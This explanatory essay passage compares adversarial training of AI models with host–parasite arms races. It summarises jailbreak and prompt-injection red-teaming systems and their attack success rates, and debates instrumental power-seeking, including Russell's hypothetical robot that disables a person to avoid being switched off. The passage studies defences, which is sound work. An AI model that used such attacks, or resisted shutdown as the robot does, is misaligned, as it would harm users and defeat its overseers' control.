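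The results for mathematical proofs were weaker. With about four times as much computation as the fixed search, the new system's best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed search and 4.07 for an existing hand-built system. These averages have standard errors of about 0.4. The new prover's lead over the hand-built one disappeared without the new system's own grader on the panel, with scores of 4.03 and 4.08 respectively.

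Iacob and colleagues also used the changes of evaluator to correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted these papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The team therefore collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This pool counted for a quarter of a reviewer's score, and the human-labelled anchor for the rest. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and was 80% accurate on the human-labelled examples.

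This correction changes what the evaluator is supposed to do, because the pool of papers to reject changes with each replacement. An anchor alone would hold every evaluator to the same fixed set of judgements. The correction also treats every paper in the pool as bad, although some may have deserved acceptance. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor limits them to the judgements it contains.

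The main comparisons use only one run of each search. The team calls the work preliminary in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, its University of Cambridge article on the first version, and says longer searches are needed to find out how far the method can scale.

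## How far does adversarial training resemble a host–parasite arms race?

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, later reviewers earned credit for rejecting papers that had fooled earlier ones. Adversarial training relies mainly on this idea. If the attacker that looks for a model's failures also learns, the attacker and model resemble a parasite and its host. Biologists have run some experiments in which both sides can evolve and others in which only one can. AI developers can similarly choose to train a model on a fixed collection of attacks or against an attacker that adapts.

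### Testing parasites on hosts from other times

A time-shift test exposes hosts from one time to parasites from another. It can distinguish an arms race that escalates from one that goes back and forth, because the two predict different results:

| Hosts exposed to today's parasites | If both sides escalate | If both sides fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts from the past | Infected most | Infected less |
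| Today's hosts | In between | Infected most |
| Hosts from the future | Infected least | Infected less |

Under escalation, each generation of parasites can overcome every defence that earlier hosts had. Under fluctuation, parasites are adapted to the host types that are common now, which differ from those that were common before. The interval between samples then matters, because if the same host types return every ten years, hosts from ten years ago will look as easy to infect as today's.

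In 2007, Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues ran this kind of test on a natural population of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that sterilises it. Both have dormant stages that survive for decades in pond mud. The team took a sediment core from a Belgian pond, hatched water fleas from successive layers, and exposed them to parasites from the same layer and from the layers just below and above. Parasites from the same layer infected the most hosts on average. The parasites' ability to infect contemporary hosts changed little over the whole period, as we would expect from fluctuation, but each infection became steadily more harmful, so one trait was cycling while another escalated.

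Laboratory work with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it shows how an arms race can give way to fluctuating selection when resistance lowers the bacteria's fitness in other ways. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Alex Hall and colleagues in which resistance and infectivity first rose together. Later, different specialised types kept replacing one another within each population, but the bacteria did not become more resistant overall, nor the viruses more infectious. The losses of fitness had built up until the bacteria could no longer respond well to selection for more resistance. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance lowers fitness more, the same two species show fluctuating selection from the start.

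In a 2011 study, Levi Morran and colleagues compared how a fixed parasite and an evolving one affected the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which can fertilise itself or mate with males. Some populations faced the same ancestral strain of a lethal bacterium in every generation. Others faced bacteria taken from worms that had just died, so the bacteria could adapt to the worms. Mating with males became more common under both treatments at first. It then declined in populations facing the fixed strain, but remained common in those facing the coevolving bacterium, which continued to select for it. Populations that could only fertilise themselves died out within 20 generations when they faced the coevolving bacterium, while populations that mated survived.

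### Matching and the effect of temperature

Many models of fluctuating selection assume matching-allele specificity. Under this assumption, a host's immune system kills any parasite it recognises as foreign, so a parasite can infect only the host type it resembles closely enough to escape recognition. This matching gives rare host types their advantage. Later models relaxed the one-to-one match but still required infection to depend on the particular combination of host and parasite.

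This requirement could be hard to meet if the best combinations change with temperature. Ramirez and Gibson (2026), in *Temperature alters specificity in a host-parasite interaction*, tested this on a root-eating worm that damages peanut crops and a bacterium related to the water flea's parasite. The bacterium's spores must stick to a worm to infect it. The researchers shook six lines of worm in water with spores from five fields, at 25, 30 and 35 °C, and examined 7,620 worms for attached spores.

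How often the spores attached clearly depended on the combination of worm and parasite at 25 and 35 °C, but not at 30 °C. The ranking of the combinations also changed with temperature. Spores from one field rarely attached to two of the worm lines at the lowest temperature but did so fairly often at the highest. The rankings at different temperatures still resembled one another, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.56 (1 means an identical order). Temperature can therefore partly change which parasite suits which host without any genetic change in either.

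The evidence is limited because each field's soil could contain several strains, the number of spores could differ between fields, and sticking to a worm is only the first step of infection. Two similar studies of water fleas found no effect of temperature, but they included host–parasite combinations in which the parasite never succeeded. Ramirez and Gibson suggest that the environment can change the chance of infection when host and parasite are partly compatible, but cannot make a fully resistant host vulnerable.

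### Hillis's sorting programs

Danny Hillis introduced simulated parasites to computing in 1990, while he was evolving sorting networks. A sorting network puts a list of numbers in order through a fixed series of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The best human-designed network for lists of 16 numbers at the time used 60 comparisons.

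Hillis first used simulated evolution to search for networks that correctly sorted a sample of test lists. The best network needed 65 comparisons. He then made the tests a second evolving population, in which each set of lists, or "parasite", scored well if the current networks failed to sort it. The best network then needed 61. Once most networks could sort an easy list, that list no longer helped a parasite's score, and harder ones replaced it. Networks that had settled on a mediocre design were repeatedly tested on lists they sorted incorrectly.

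The definition of a correct network stayed the same throughout. A network sorts every possible list of 16 numbers if it sorts all 65,536 lists made only of zeros and ones, so Hillis could in principle have used one complete, unchanging test. The parasites at each stage were a well-chosen subset of that test. As they changed, the effective objective changed too, but the best possible network stayed the same. For water fleas under matching-allele specificity, by contrast, no single type of host is best against every mixture of parasites.

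### A minimum over a maximum

In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues put adversarial training for image classifiers into a form that makes the same point mathematically. They looked for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ an attacker's change to the image, and $S$ the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. For example, $S$ might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed change, and training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of this loss.

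If the images, the loss $L$ and the set $S$ stay fixed, the worst-case loss is a fixed function of $\theta$. The most damaging attack changes as the model learns, but the same parameters would have the same worst-case loss at any point in training. A GAN's generator likewise minimizes a fixed function if its discriminator is always optimal for the current generator.

A small example shows why the attacker nevertheless needs to keep up. Suppose that a model has one parameter and that only two attacks are possible, with losses

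$$L_A = (\theta - 1)^2 \qquad\qquad L_B = (\theta + 1)^2$$

At $\theta = 0.5$, attack B has the higher loss, at 2.25. A developer who trains on B alone until its loss is zero ends up at $\theta = -1$, where A has a loss of 4. Training on A alone then moves the model to $\theta = 1$, where B has a loss of 4, and the cycle repeats. A developer who switches after every small step to whichever attack has the higher loss stays close to $\theta = 0$, where both losses are 1 and the worst-case loss is at its minimum. Only this second method trains on the worst-case loss, although that objective is fixed in both cases.

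Real attackers rarely find the maximum. The loss on the attacks they find is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a weak attacker can make a model look safer than it is. The problem is much larger for language models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words or word fragments allows $10^{100}$ prompts of only 20 fragments. If the judge is fixed, the worst-case loss over all these prompts is still a fixed function of the model, but nobody can calculate it. Training therefore uses the attacks that a particular attacker finds, and those change as the attacker learns.

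### One model that attacks and defends

Many researchers have recently trained language models to resist two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent follows it instead of the user's instructions.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make it harder to handle correctly, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate, fixed classifier judges the result. Half of the original requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker can win by getting either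 a harmful answer or a refusal of a harmless request, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

The team also proves a safety guarantee for a simplified version of the game. The defender can always refuse, which scores 0, so at an equilibrium it scores at least 0 on average. If any prompt could bring its score below 0, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium. Every response at an equilibrium is therefore one that the judge rates as safe. But training may not reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy.

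To find out whether it helps to have an adapting attacker, Liu and colleagues trained otherwise similar defenders on a fixed set of attacks. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attacks that succeed, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
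| Attacks that succeed, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Win rate in general conversation | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

The adapting attacker helped on two of these three sets of attacks and made no difference on the third. The largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the requests that the attacker rewrote during training, so it is not an entirely independent test.

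Training for both models in the table also included ordinary conversation. Without it, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against the Self-RedTeam model fell further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate in conversation dropped to 21.0%. Training on fixed attacks without conversation caused a similar drop, so the effect is not specific to self-play.

Attack programs that adapt to their target model are a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of three such programs by an average of 31% across three model sizes. But the training used only single requests, and the program that attacks over several turns of conversation still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time, down from 76% to 88% before training.

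The fixed opponent also harmed the attacker by narrowing its range of tactics. When the attacker trained against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks came to use a single tactic, compared with at most 30% for any tactic in self-play. A defender that learns to block one tactic makes it ineffective, much as parasites reduce the fitness of a common type of host.

### Separate attackers, populations and judges

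Other systems train the attacker and defender as separate models. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe Microsoft's AdvGRPO, which updates the attacker for ten steps while the defender is frozen, then does the reverse. Separate judges' scores reward the defender for resisting attacks and for giving useful answers to harmless requests. The team compared its defenders with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, an earlier system that also trains two models. All the defenders started from the same model with 7 billion parameters, and the first three columns of figures give the share of attacks that succeeded:

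| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame was the safest overall but refused many more harmless requests. The larger AdvGRPO attacker produced a safer defender than the smaller one, but that defender answered only 88.8% of a second set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 99.2% for the original model. Scores for knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The figures for the two earlier systems come from AdvGame's developers and may be unfair to Self-RedTeam, whose own developers report that it answered 96.0% of the XSTest requests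 at this model size.

Training worked better when the attacker had a head start. When both sides began untrained, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. The attacker also settled on a narrow range of approaches even though the defender was learning, and two techniques for varying its output did not fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this narrow range may explain why the defender remained fairly weak against DAN, whose attacks are unlike those in training.

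*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge. The attacker, the defender and an evaluator take turns learning, and the evaluator learns from the majority vote of several other models. The evaluator gives the defender −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe, helpful answer. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on one benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another. Reasoning scores stayed about the same. These figures compare the defender with itself before this training, not with a defender trained on fixed attacks, and the tests did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

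A comparison of attackers isolates the effect of training the attacker, defender and evaluator together. When all three learned, the variety of attacks scored 0.588 on a scale where 1 is the most varied. When only the attacker learned, variety fell to 0.156. Like a parasite that has met only one host, that attacker had become a specialist. It succeeded more often than the jointly trained attacker against one weak model (95% versus 85%) but less often against a stronger one (2.8% versus 6.6%).

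In *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's AWS AI, an attacker hides a security weakness in a change to a program and a defender reviews the change. The researchers train four attackers and four defenders together because a single pair tended to settle on one strategy and stop learning. Every 50 rounds, the system replaces the weakest member of a population with an altered copy or a combination of stronger ones. The attacker earns a reward only if its program builds, passes its tests and can be exploited, which the system checks by running it.

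The defender averaged 64.8% accuracy on safe and unsafe changes in four applications left out of its training. Guessing would score 50%, and ordinary training on labelled security examples scored 5.5 percentage points lower than the defender. The same method reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 36.0% to 4.6%, while an existing safety filter reduced it to 8.9%. Pahwa and colleagues warn that the defender's reward keeps rising if the attacker stops improving, so they measure progress against an outside attacker and against opponents from earlier in training.

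### A time-shift test for language models

OpenAI has used this approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computation as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. The attacker faced several defenders that were learning at the same time, and it could test an attack on a defender before submitting it. OpenAI then used the resulting attacks in training GPT-5.6.

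Smaller experiments compared defenders trained against three attackers: a fixed language model, the same kind of model that could test its attacks first, and an attacker that learned. The defender trained against the learning attacker was the most robust on tests not used in training.

The team also tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender, which amounts to a time-shift test. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, a pattern of escalation rather than fluctuation. As in TriPlay-RL, attackers trained against a fixed defender beat that defender more often but did worse against others.

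The attacker did specialise when it faced nine different frozen models. Attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. This is closer to how parasites match their hosts, and it suggests that an attacker can improve in general while many of its individual attacks remain specific to particular models.

GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack that had succeeded in a 2025 public competition, except for one apparent failure that turned out to be a grading error. In a time-shift experiment, these attacks would correspond to parasites from the past, against which an escalating defender should do well. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in a similar set of scenarios. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this result does not show how it would do against an attacker trained afterwards to beat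 it. On whole classes of attacks and tasks kept out of training, it resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks. GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in many ways besides adversarial training, so its advantage over them is not due only to that training.

### Go programs and their exploiters

In Go, researchers have trained a new attacker against a finished defender. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze a copy and trained a second program solely to beat it. Amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

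Self-play had not protected KataGo because its training opponents were versions of itself, which did not play this way. Its win rate against them therefore could not have revealed the weakness.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. The first trained it on positions that its developers had built to show the weakness. The second repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained the program against it. The third used a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same general idea, so the defences handled particular examples without removing the underlying weakness.

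Defenses have failed even in Go, which should be an easy case for defenders because the rules are fixed, the board is small compared with the range of things people can write, and the winner is always clear. These failures are a reason to distrust a low attack success rate for any model that has not been tested against a newly trained attacker.

### One developer on both sides

In adversarial training, one developer controls both sides and wants the defender to win, whereas hosts and parasites don't evolve for each other's benefit. The developer can give the attacker a head start, reward it for variety, or keep using earlier opponents. The developer can also stop training and keep whichever defender performed best.

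The developer also decides what counts as a successful attack, whereas a parasite that infects a host has succeeded without anyone having to confirm it. The systems for language models mostly rely on a fallible judge, so the attacker may learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly labels harmful, and the defender may learn to produce harmful answers that the judge fails to flag. The two sides can also drift if the judge is learning. *Peer Pressure*'s code-security contest is closer to nature in this respect, because running the program shows whether the weakness is real.

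These differences make the target in adversarial training easier to control than the one a host faces. When the judge and the set of allowed attacks are fixed, the worst-case loss is a fixed function, and the developer can train on it more closely by making the attacker stronger. Hosts that face matching parasites have no such fixed target.

### What resistance costs

Resistance made the bacteria grow less well, which eventually stopped the escalation. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the loss of useful behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier defence that made one model almost perfectly safe but reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Another preserved the model's abilities but hardly made it safer.

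The penalty for resistance arises differently, though. A bacterium that uses energy on resistance automatically leaves fewer descendants, whereas a model that refuses harmless requests loses nothing in training unless the developer includes such requests and rewards good answers to them. The newer systems do this, and most of them kept knowledge and reasoning scores steady, which may be why their defenders could go on improving. The developer can also change the penalty. If customers complain about refusals, the next round of training may favour a model that is more helpful and easier to attack.

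Host populations often lose resistance when a parasite becomes rare, because resistance makes hosts reproduce less and no longer benefits them. A released model's parameters don't change when an attack becomes rare, so the model can lose its defence only if developers train it again. They can prevent the loss by keeping the old attacks in the training data.

### Many copies of one model

A population of snails contains many genotypes, so a parasite that adapts to one still fails against others. A company may serve the same language model to millions of people, so an attack that works on one copy will usually work on the rest, though differences in the surrounding software and randomness in the output can make it fail on some. In this respect the model is more like the self-fertilising worms that coevolving bacteria wiped out than a natural population.

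Using several models from different developers might restore some of the protection that diversity gives to hosts, but the evidence is mixed. Some of GPT-Red's attacks worked on only one model, whereas AdvGRPO's best attacker, which used several turns of conversation, succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time against three models it had not been trained against. Shared weaknesses, perhaps from similar training data, reduce the benefit of using several models.

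There may still be an advantage to being rare. Data thieves gain more from attacking a widely used model than an obscure one, so popular models probably attract more effort. This would be negative frequency-dependent selection among models if developers or customers moved away from the models most harmed by attacks. Adversarial training inside a single company lacks this effect.

### Attackers who appear after release

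Parasites often have shorter generations than their hosts, which lets them adapt faster. During adversarial training, the developer sets how fast each side adapts. For example, AdvGRPO alternates every ten steps and TriPlay-RL every 200. After release, the model's parameters usually stay fixed until the next version, while attackers can try something new every few minutes. This is the reverse of the worm experiment's treatments in which the host evolved and the parasite did not.

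Developers can respond by releasing new versions, or by changing the filters and permissions around a model without retraining it. OpenAI used earlier forms of GPT-Red in training each of its main models from GPT-5.2 onwards, and GPT-Red's attacks succeeded up to twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. Each change gives outside attackers a new target, so the two sides coevolve over several releases, though in large and irregular steps.

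Outside attackers also choose their own methods, whereas GPT-Red could alter only one tool's response or a small set of unprotected files in each task during training. This restriction is part of $S$ in the min–max formula, and performing well over $S$ does not guarantee that a model will perform well beyond it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not. The set of possible attacks also grows when a model gains new abilities. For example, a model that starts to read images is exposed to attacks hidden in them, which its earlier training against text attacks may not cover.

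## Could competitive training give AI systems drives for status and dominance?

Adversarial training makes a model better at beating or resisting an opponent. In animals, contests have shaped motives as well as skills. People often want to outrank others even when a higher rank brings them nothing else, and some researchers worry that AI systems trained against rivals could acquire similar drives. Others think these researchers are projecting human psychology onto machines with a very different history. Knowing why contests favour such drives in animals helps in judging between these views.

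### Hawks and doves

John Maynard Smith and George Price began the modern study of animal contests in 1973. In the Hawk–Dove game, which grew out of their work, two animals compete for a prize. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. Suppose the prize adds 2 points to an animal's score and an injury subtracts 6. Two doves get 1 each on average, and a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, for an average of −2.

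| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's payoff | −2 | 2 |
| Dove's payoff | 0 | 1 |

If $h$ is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk averages $2 - 4h$ and a dove averages $1 - h$. In a population of doves, a single hawk gets twice as much as everyone else, so hawks spread. They stop spreading at $h = 1/3$, where both types average 2/3. Beyond that point hawks meet each other so often that doves do better. This is negative frequency-dependent selection, and it leaves everyone worse off than in a population of doves, because the mean payoff is

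$$1 - 3h^2$$

which falls from 1 to 2/3 as the hawks reach their final share.

When an injury does more harm than the prize is worth, the final share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the harm from injury. If the harm is less than the value of the prize, hawks take over completely. Contests therefore favour aggression only up to a point that depends on the stakes. They also favour strength, convincing threats, good judgement of a rival's strength, and a readiness to back down.

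### From contests to hierarchies

So far each contest has been between strangers. If the same two animals meet repeatedly and recognise each other, the loser of an early fight can yield from then on. The winner then gets 2 at each meeting and the loser gets 0. Their average is 1, as high as in a population of doves, because neither gets hurt. The loser would like to change places, but fighting an equally strong rival would get it −2 on average, so it does better by yielding.

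Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) call this a dominance relationship in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A group's dominance hierarchy is the full set of these relationships. Biologists first described such hierarchies in captive chickens, hence the term "pecking order", and have since studied them in fish, dogs, elephants and primates. A hierarchy prevents fights from escalating, but it also makes rank valuable, since an animal that wins early may get the first choice of food or mates for a long time. If wanting to win leads an animal to compete when competing is beneficial, selection can favour that desire as a drive, like hunger.

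In 1979 and 1983 the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard described a wider process, social selection, in which individuals reproduce more because they outcompete members of their own species for mates, food, nest sites or anything else that others want. Success is relative, so no amount of a winning trait is enough. A coat only needs to be thick enough to keep an animal warm through the winter, but antlers that beat every rival today will be only average if the rivals' descendants grow larger ones.

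What eventually stops the escalation is a cost outside the contest. Suppose that two males have antlers of size $x$ and $y$, that the first wins a prize $V$ with probability $x/(x+y)$, and that each unit of antler costs $c$. The first male's payoff is

$$V\,\frac{x}{x+y} - cx$$

and neither male gains from a further change once both antlers have reached $V/4c$. With a prize of 8 and a cost of 1, that size is 2, and each male's payoff is 2. They would each get 3 if both stayed at size 1, but then either could gain by growing larger. Halving the cost doubles the final size. If the antlers cost nothing, they would never stop growing. A software agent pays no price for aggression or boasting unless its scoring rule or environment includes one.

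### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argued that intelligence helps an agent pursue goals but does not supply them. In their view, the two seem linked to us because our ancestors were violent primates who used intelligence to gain social dominance, which led to more offspring. They argued that AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

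Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are largely solitary. The females do not seek dominance, though the males sometimes fight over them.

Steven Pinker had made a similar argument a year earlier in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He wrote that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is "an inherently competitive process". He argued that an intelligent system that people designed could just as easily be entirely selfless.

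The elephants are good evidence that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance, assuming that the two sexes are about equally intelligent. But natural selection shaped both sexes, so its absence can't be what makes the females more peaceful. The males fight because they compete for something that only winners get. If this competition is what matters, the fact that natural selection didn't shape AI systems is reassuring only as long as their training doesn't include similar contests. Pinker's contrast between design and evolution has a related weakness, because developers design the scoring rule and the training process but don't write a neural network's motives by hand. In the capture-the-flag experiment, selection even changed the agents' internal rewards.

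### Power as a means to other goals

Other researchers reply that an AI system could seek power without any drive for it. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with many different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help achieve almost any goal. He called these tendencies "drives", but in the terms used here they are means to other goals.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a public exchange that followed the Scientific American article. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, pressing the button raises the robot's expected reward from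 0.99 to 1. The best policy is therefore to press it, even if the robot has no emotions or survival instinct.

LeCun replied that only a very foolish developer would build such a robot without safeguards. In the example, any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button makes it better to leave the person alone. He added that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also said that developers could add new terms to its objective if problems appeared, and that specialised machines could stop a robot that went wrong. Zador doubted that attacking people would often be the best plan, because they might retaliate.

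Russell answered that developers already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took the click objective as an example of the mistake, while LeCun took the change as evidence that companies can correct such mistakes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, thought the main disagreement was over whether people can deal with the gap between an AI system's objective and what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but Russell might not.

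LeCun also claimed that goals pursued only as means to other ends are much weaker motives than built-in drives, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. This example is weak evidence because an animal that lives alone and finds its own food has little to gain from dominating others, so it would have little reason to try even if such goals were powerful motives.

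The instrumental argument has other critics. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the inference that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for many goals. Something can improve an agent's chances and still not be worth the effort. A second printer would make a student slightly more likely to hand in an essay on time, but few students buy one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much we can predict from it, because which option gives an agent the most power can depend on what the agent wants. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, complains in *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that both sides of the 2019 debate should have discussed how likely power-seeking is to be the best policy, or to result from training.

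If Russell is right, a lack of status drives would not make AI systems safe. But LeCun's reassurance that the coffee robot has no further use for self-protection after the delivery would not apply to a system that wanted to outrank others for its own sake, because that system would never be finished.

### Training and markets as sources of selection

A second reply is that developers might recreate the competition our ancestors faced. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* argues that training many agents together is one of the most likely and most dangerous routes to artificial general intelligence, because both competition and cooperation were important in the evolution of human intelligence. An agent that always earned rewards by gathering resources or beating rivals could come to value those things for their own sake. It might then keep pursuing them in the wider world, outside the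 game.

Optimists can fairly reply that human social life also produced friendship, a sense of fairness and altruism, so the overall effect of training agents together is hard to predict. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* itself predicts that such training will make new safety techniques possible. Developers also control which agents compete and for what, so they can reward sharing or penalise attacks that gain nothing. LeCun's point that people can directly change a machine's objective also applies here, but changing it only helps if developers notice the drive before it does harm.

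A third reply concerns competition in the market rather than in training. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will act on AI systems because developers produce varied systems, new versions inherit much from old ones, and some versions spread more widely than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on this argument, predicts that the process will favour "selfish" traits, meaning traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. A system can have such traits without selfish motives, for example if it helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well.

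But customers and developers decide which systems spread, and they can choose obedient ones, as people did when they bred dogs from wolves. LeCun compares controlling AI systems to controlling companies, which societies have long done through laws, though he concedes that this sometimes fails. Market selection is also a weaker reason to expect status drives than to expect a gradual loss of human control. A model gains users by being useful or persuasive, and it usually gains nothing by making a rival model back down.

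### Aggression that depends on the setting

Experiments with learning agents can test parts of this dispute. An early example is *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Joel Leibo and other researchers at DeepMind. In one of its two games, two agents collected apples, and each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Firing the beam earned no reward. The agents learned to use it often when apples were scarce and much less when they were plentiful.

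In the other game, two wolves chased a prey animal. Each wolf near the capture earned a reward, which was larger if both wolves were close by. A larger group bonus, or a larger radius within which a wolf counted as present, led to more cooperation. When policies from cooperative and less cooperative settings played against one another, the payoffs could form a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken (also called Hawk–Dove), depending on the settings.

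Agents with larger neural networks became more aggressive in the apple game but more cooperative in the wolf game. This supports Zador and LeCun's claim that greater ability doesn't lead to dominance by itself. It also supports their critics, because the same learning method produced aggression whenever aggression earned more reward. Each agent learned in only one setting, so the results don't show whether an aggressive agent would stop firing if apples became plentiful.

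In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) simulated 200,000 agents playing Hawk–Dove against random opponents. Each agent could play hawk with any probability and adjusted that probability after every meeting. The population's average approached the mixture that evolutionary theory predicts, which is one-third hawk with the payoffs used above. But most individuals became almost pure hawks or almost pure doves, even though they all used the same learning rule. Bouteiller and colleagues expect that permanent pairs would each have settled into one hawk and one dove.

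They also tried a learning rule in which each agent predicts how its opponent will learn from the encounter and takes this into account. When a single agent trained against itself with this rule, it chose hawk 70% of the time, which gave both sides a lower payoff than the ordinary rule did. Each side was in effect counting on the other to back down. The extra hawk play disappeared in the large population. When the two kinds of learner were mixed, each kind made up about half of the hawks and half of the doves. Anticipating rivals therefore made agents more aggressive in self-play but not in a large population.

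### Artificial pecking orders

Rachum and colleagues gave their agents a way to recognise one another. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents. In each round, the agents split into random pairs and played one game of chicken, and each agent could observe only its opponent's identity number. If both yielded, each got 0. If one attacked and the other yielded, the attacker got 5 and the other got −2. If both attacked, each got −10.

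If agents can't tell opponents apart, the equilibrium is for each to attack 38% of the time, with an average payoff of −0.77. A pair with a settled dominance relationship averages 1.5 per agent, which is more than if both always yielded. In every sample population that Rachum and colleagues describe in detail, the agents formed such relationships and kept the resulting hierarchy. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A.

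Six individuals can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 random rankings would include about 245 different ones. Which agent ended up on top therefore seems to have been nearly random. No agent was stronger than the others, so the hierarchy depended only on what each agent expected the others to do.

The dominance relationships depended on agents recognizing one another, and they weakened as Rachum and colleagues replaced more of the identity numbers with random ones. The hierarchies could also persist when members were replaced. After the team placed two experienced agents in a group with four untrained ones, the relationships among the four newcomers matched the original hierarchy 80% of the time in the median case, compared with 50% by chance. An agent that tries to attack a superior usually gets a reward of −10, so the experienced agents in effect punish newcomers that do not act according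 to their rank.

The agents' hierarchy resembles a pecking order in hens or mice, but it is not evidence of a drive for rank. Higher rank always earned more reward, and the agents at the bottom kept yielding instead of trying to rise. Each agent's policy amounted to five probabilities, one for attacking each opponent. A system this simple could learn whom to attack but could hardly have a general desire for status.

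### Language models that compete for an audience

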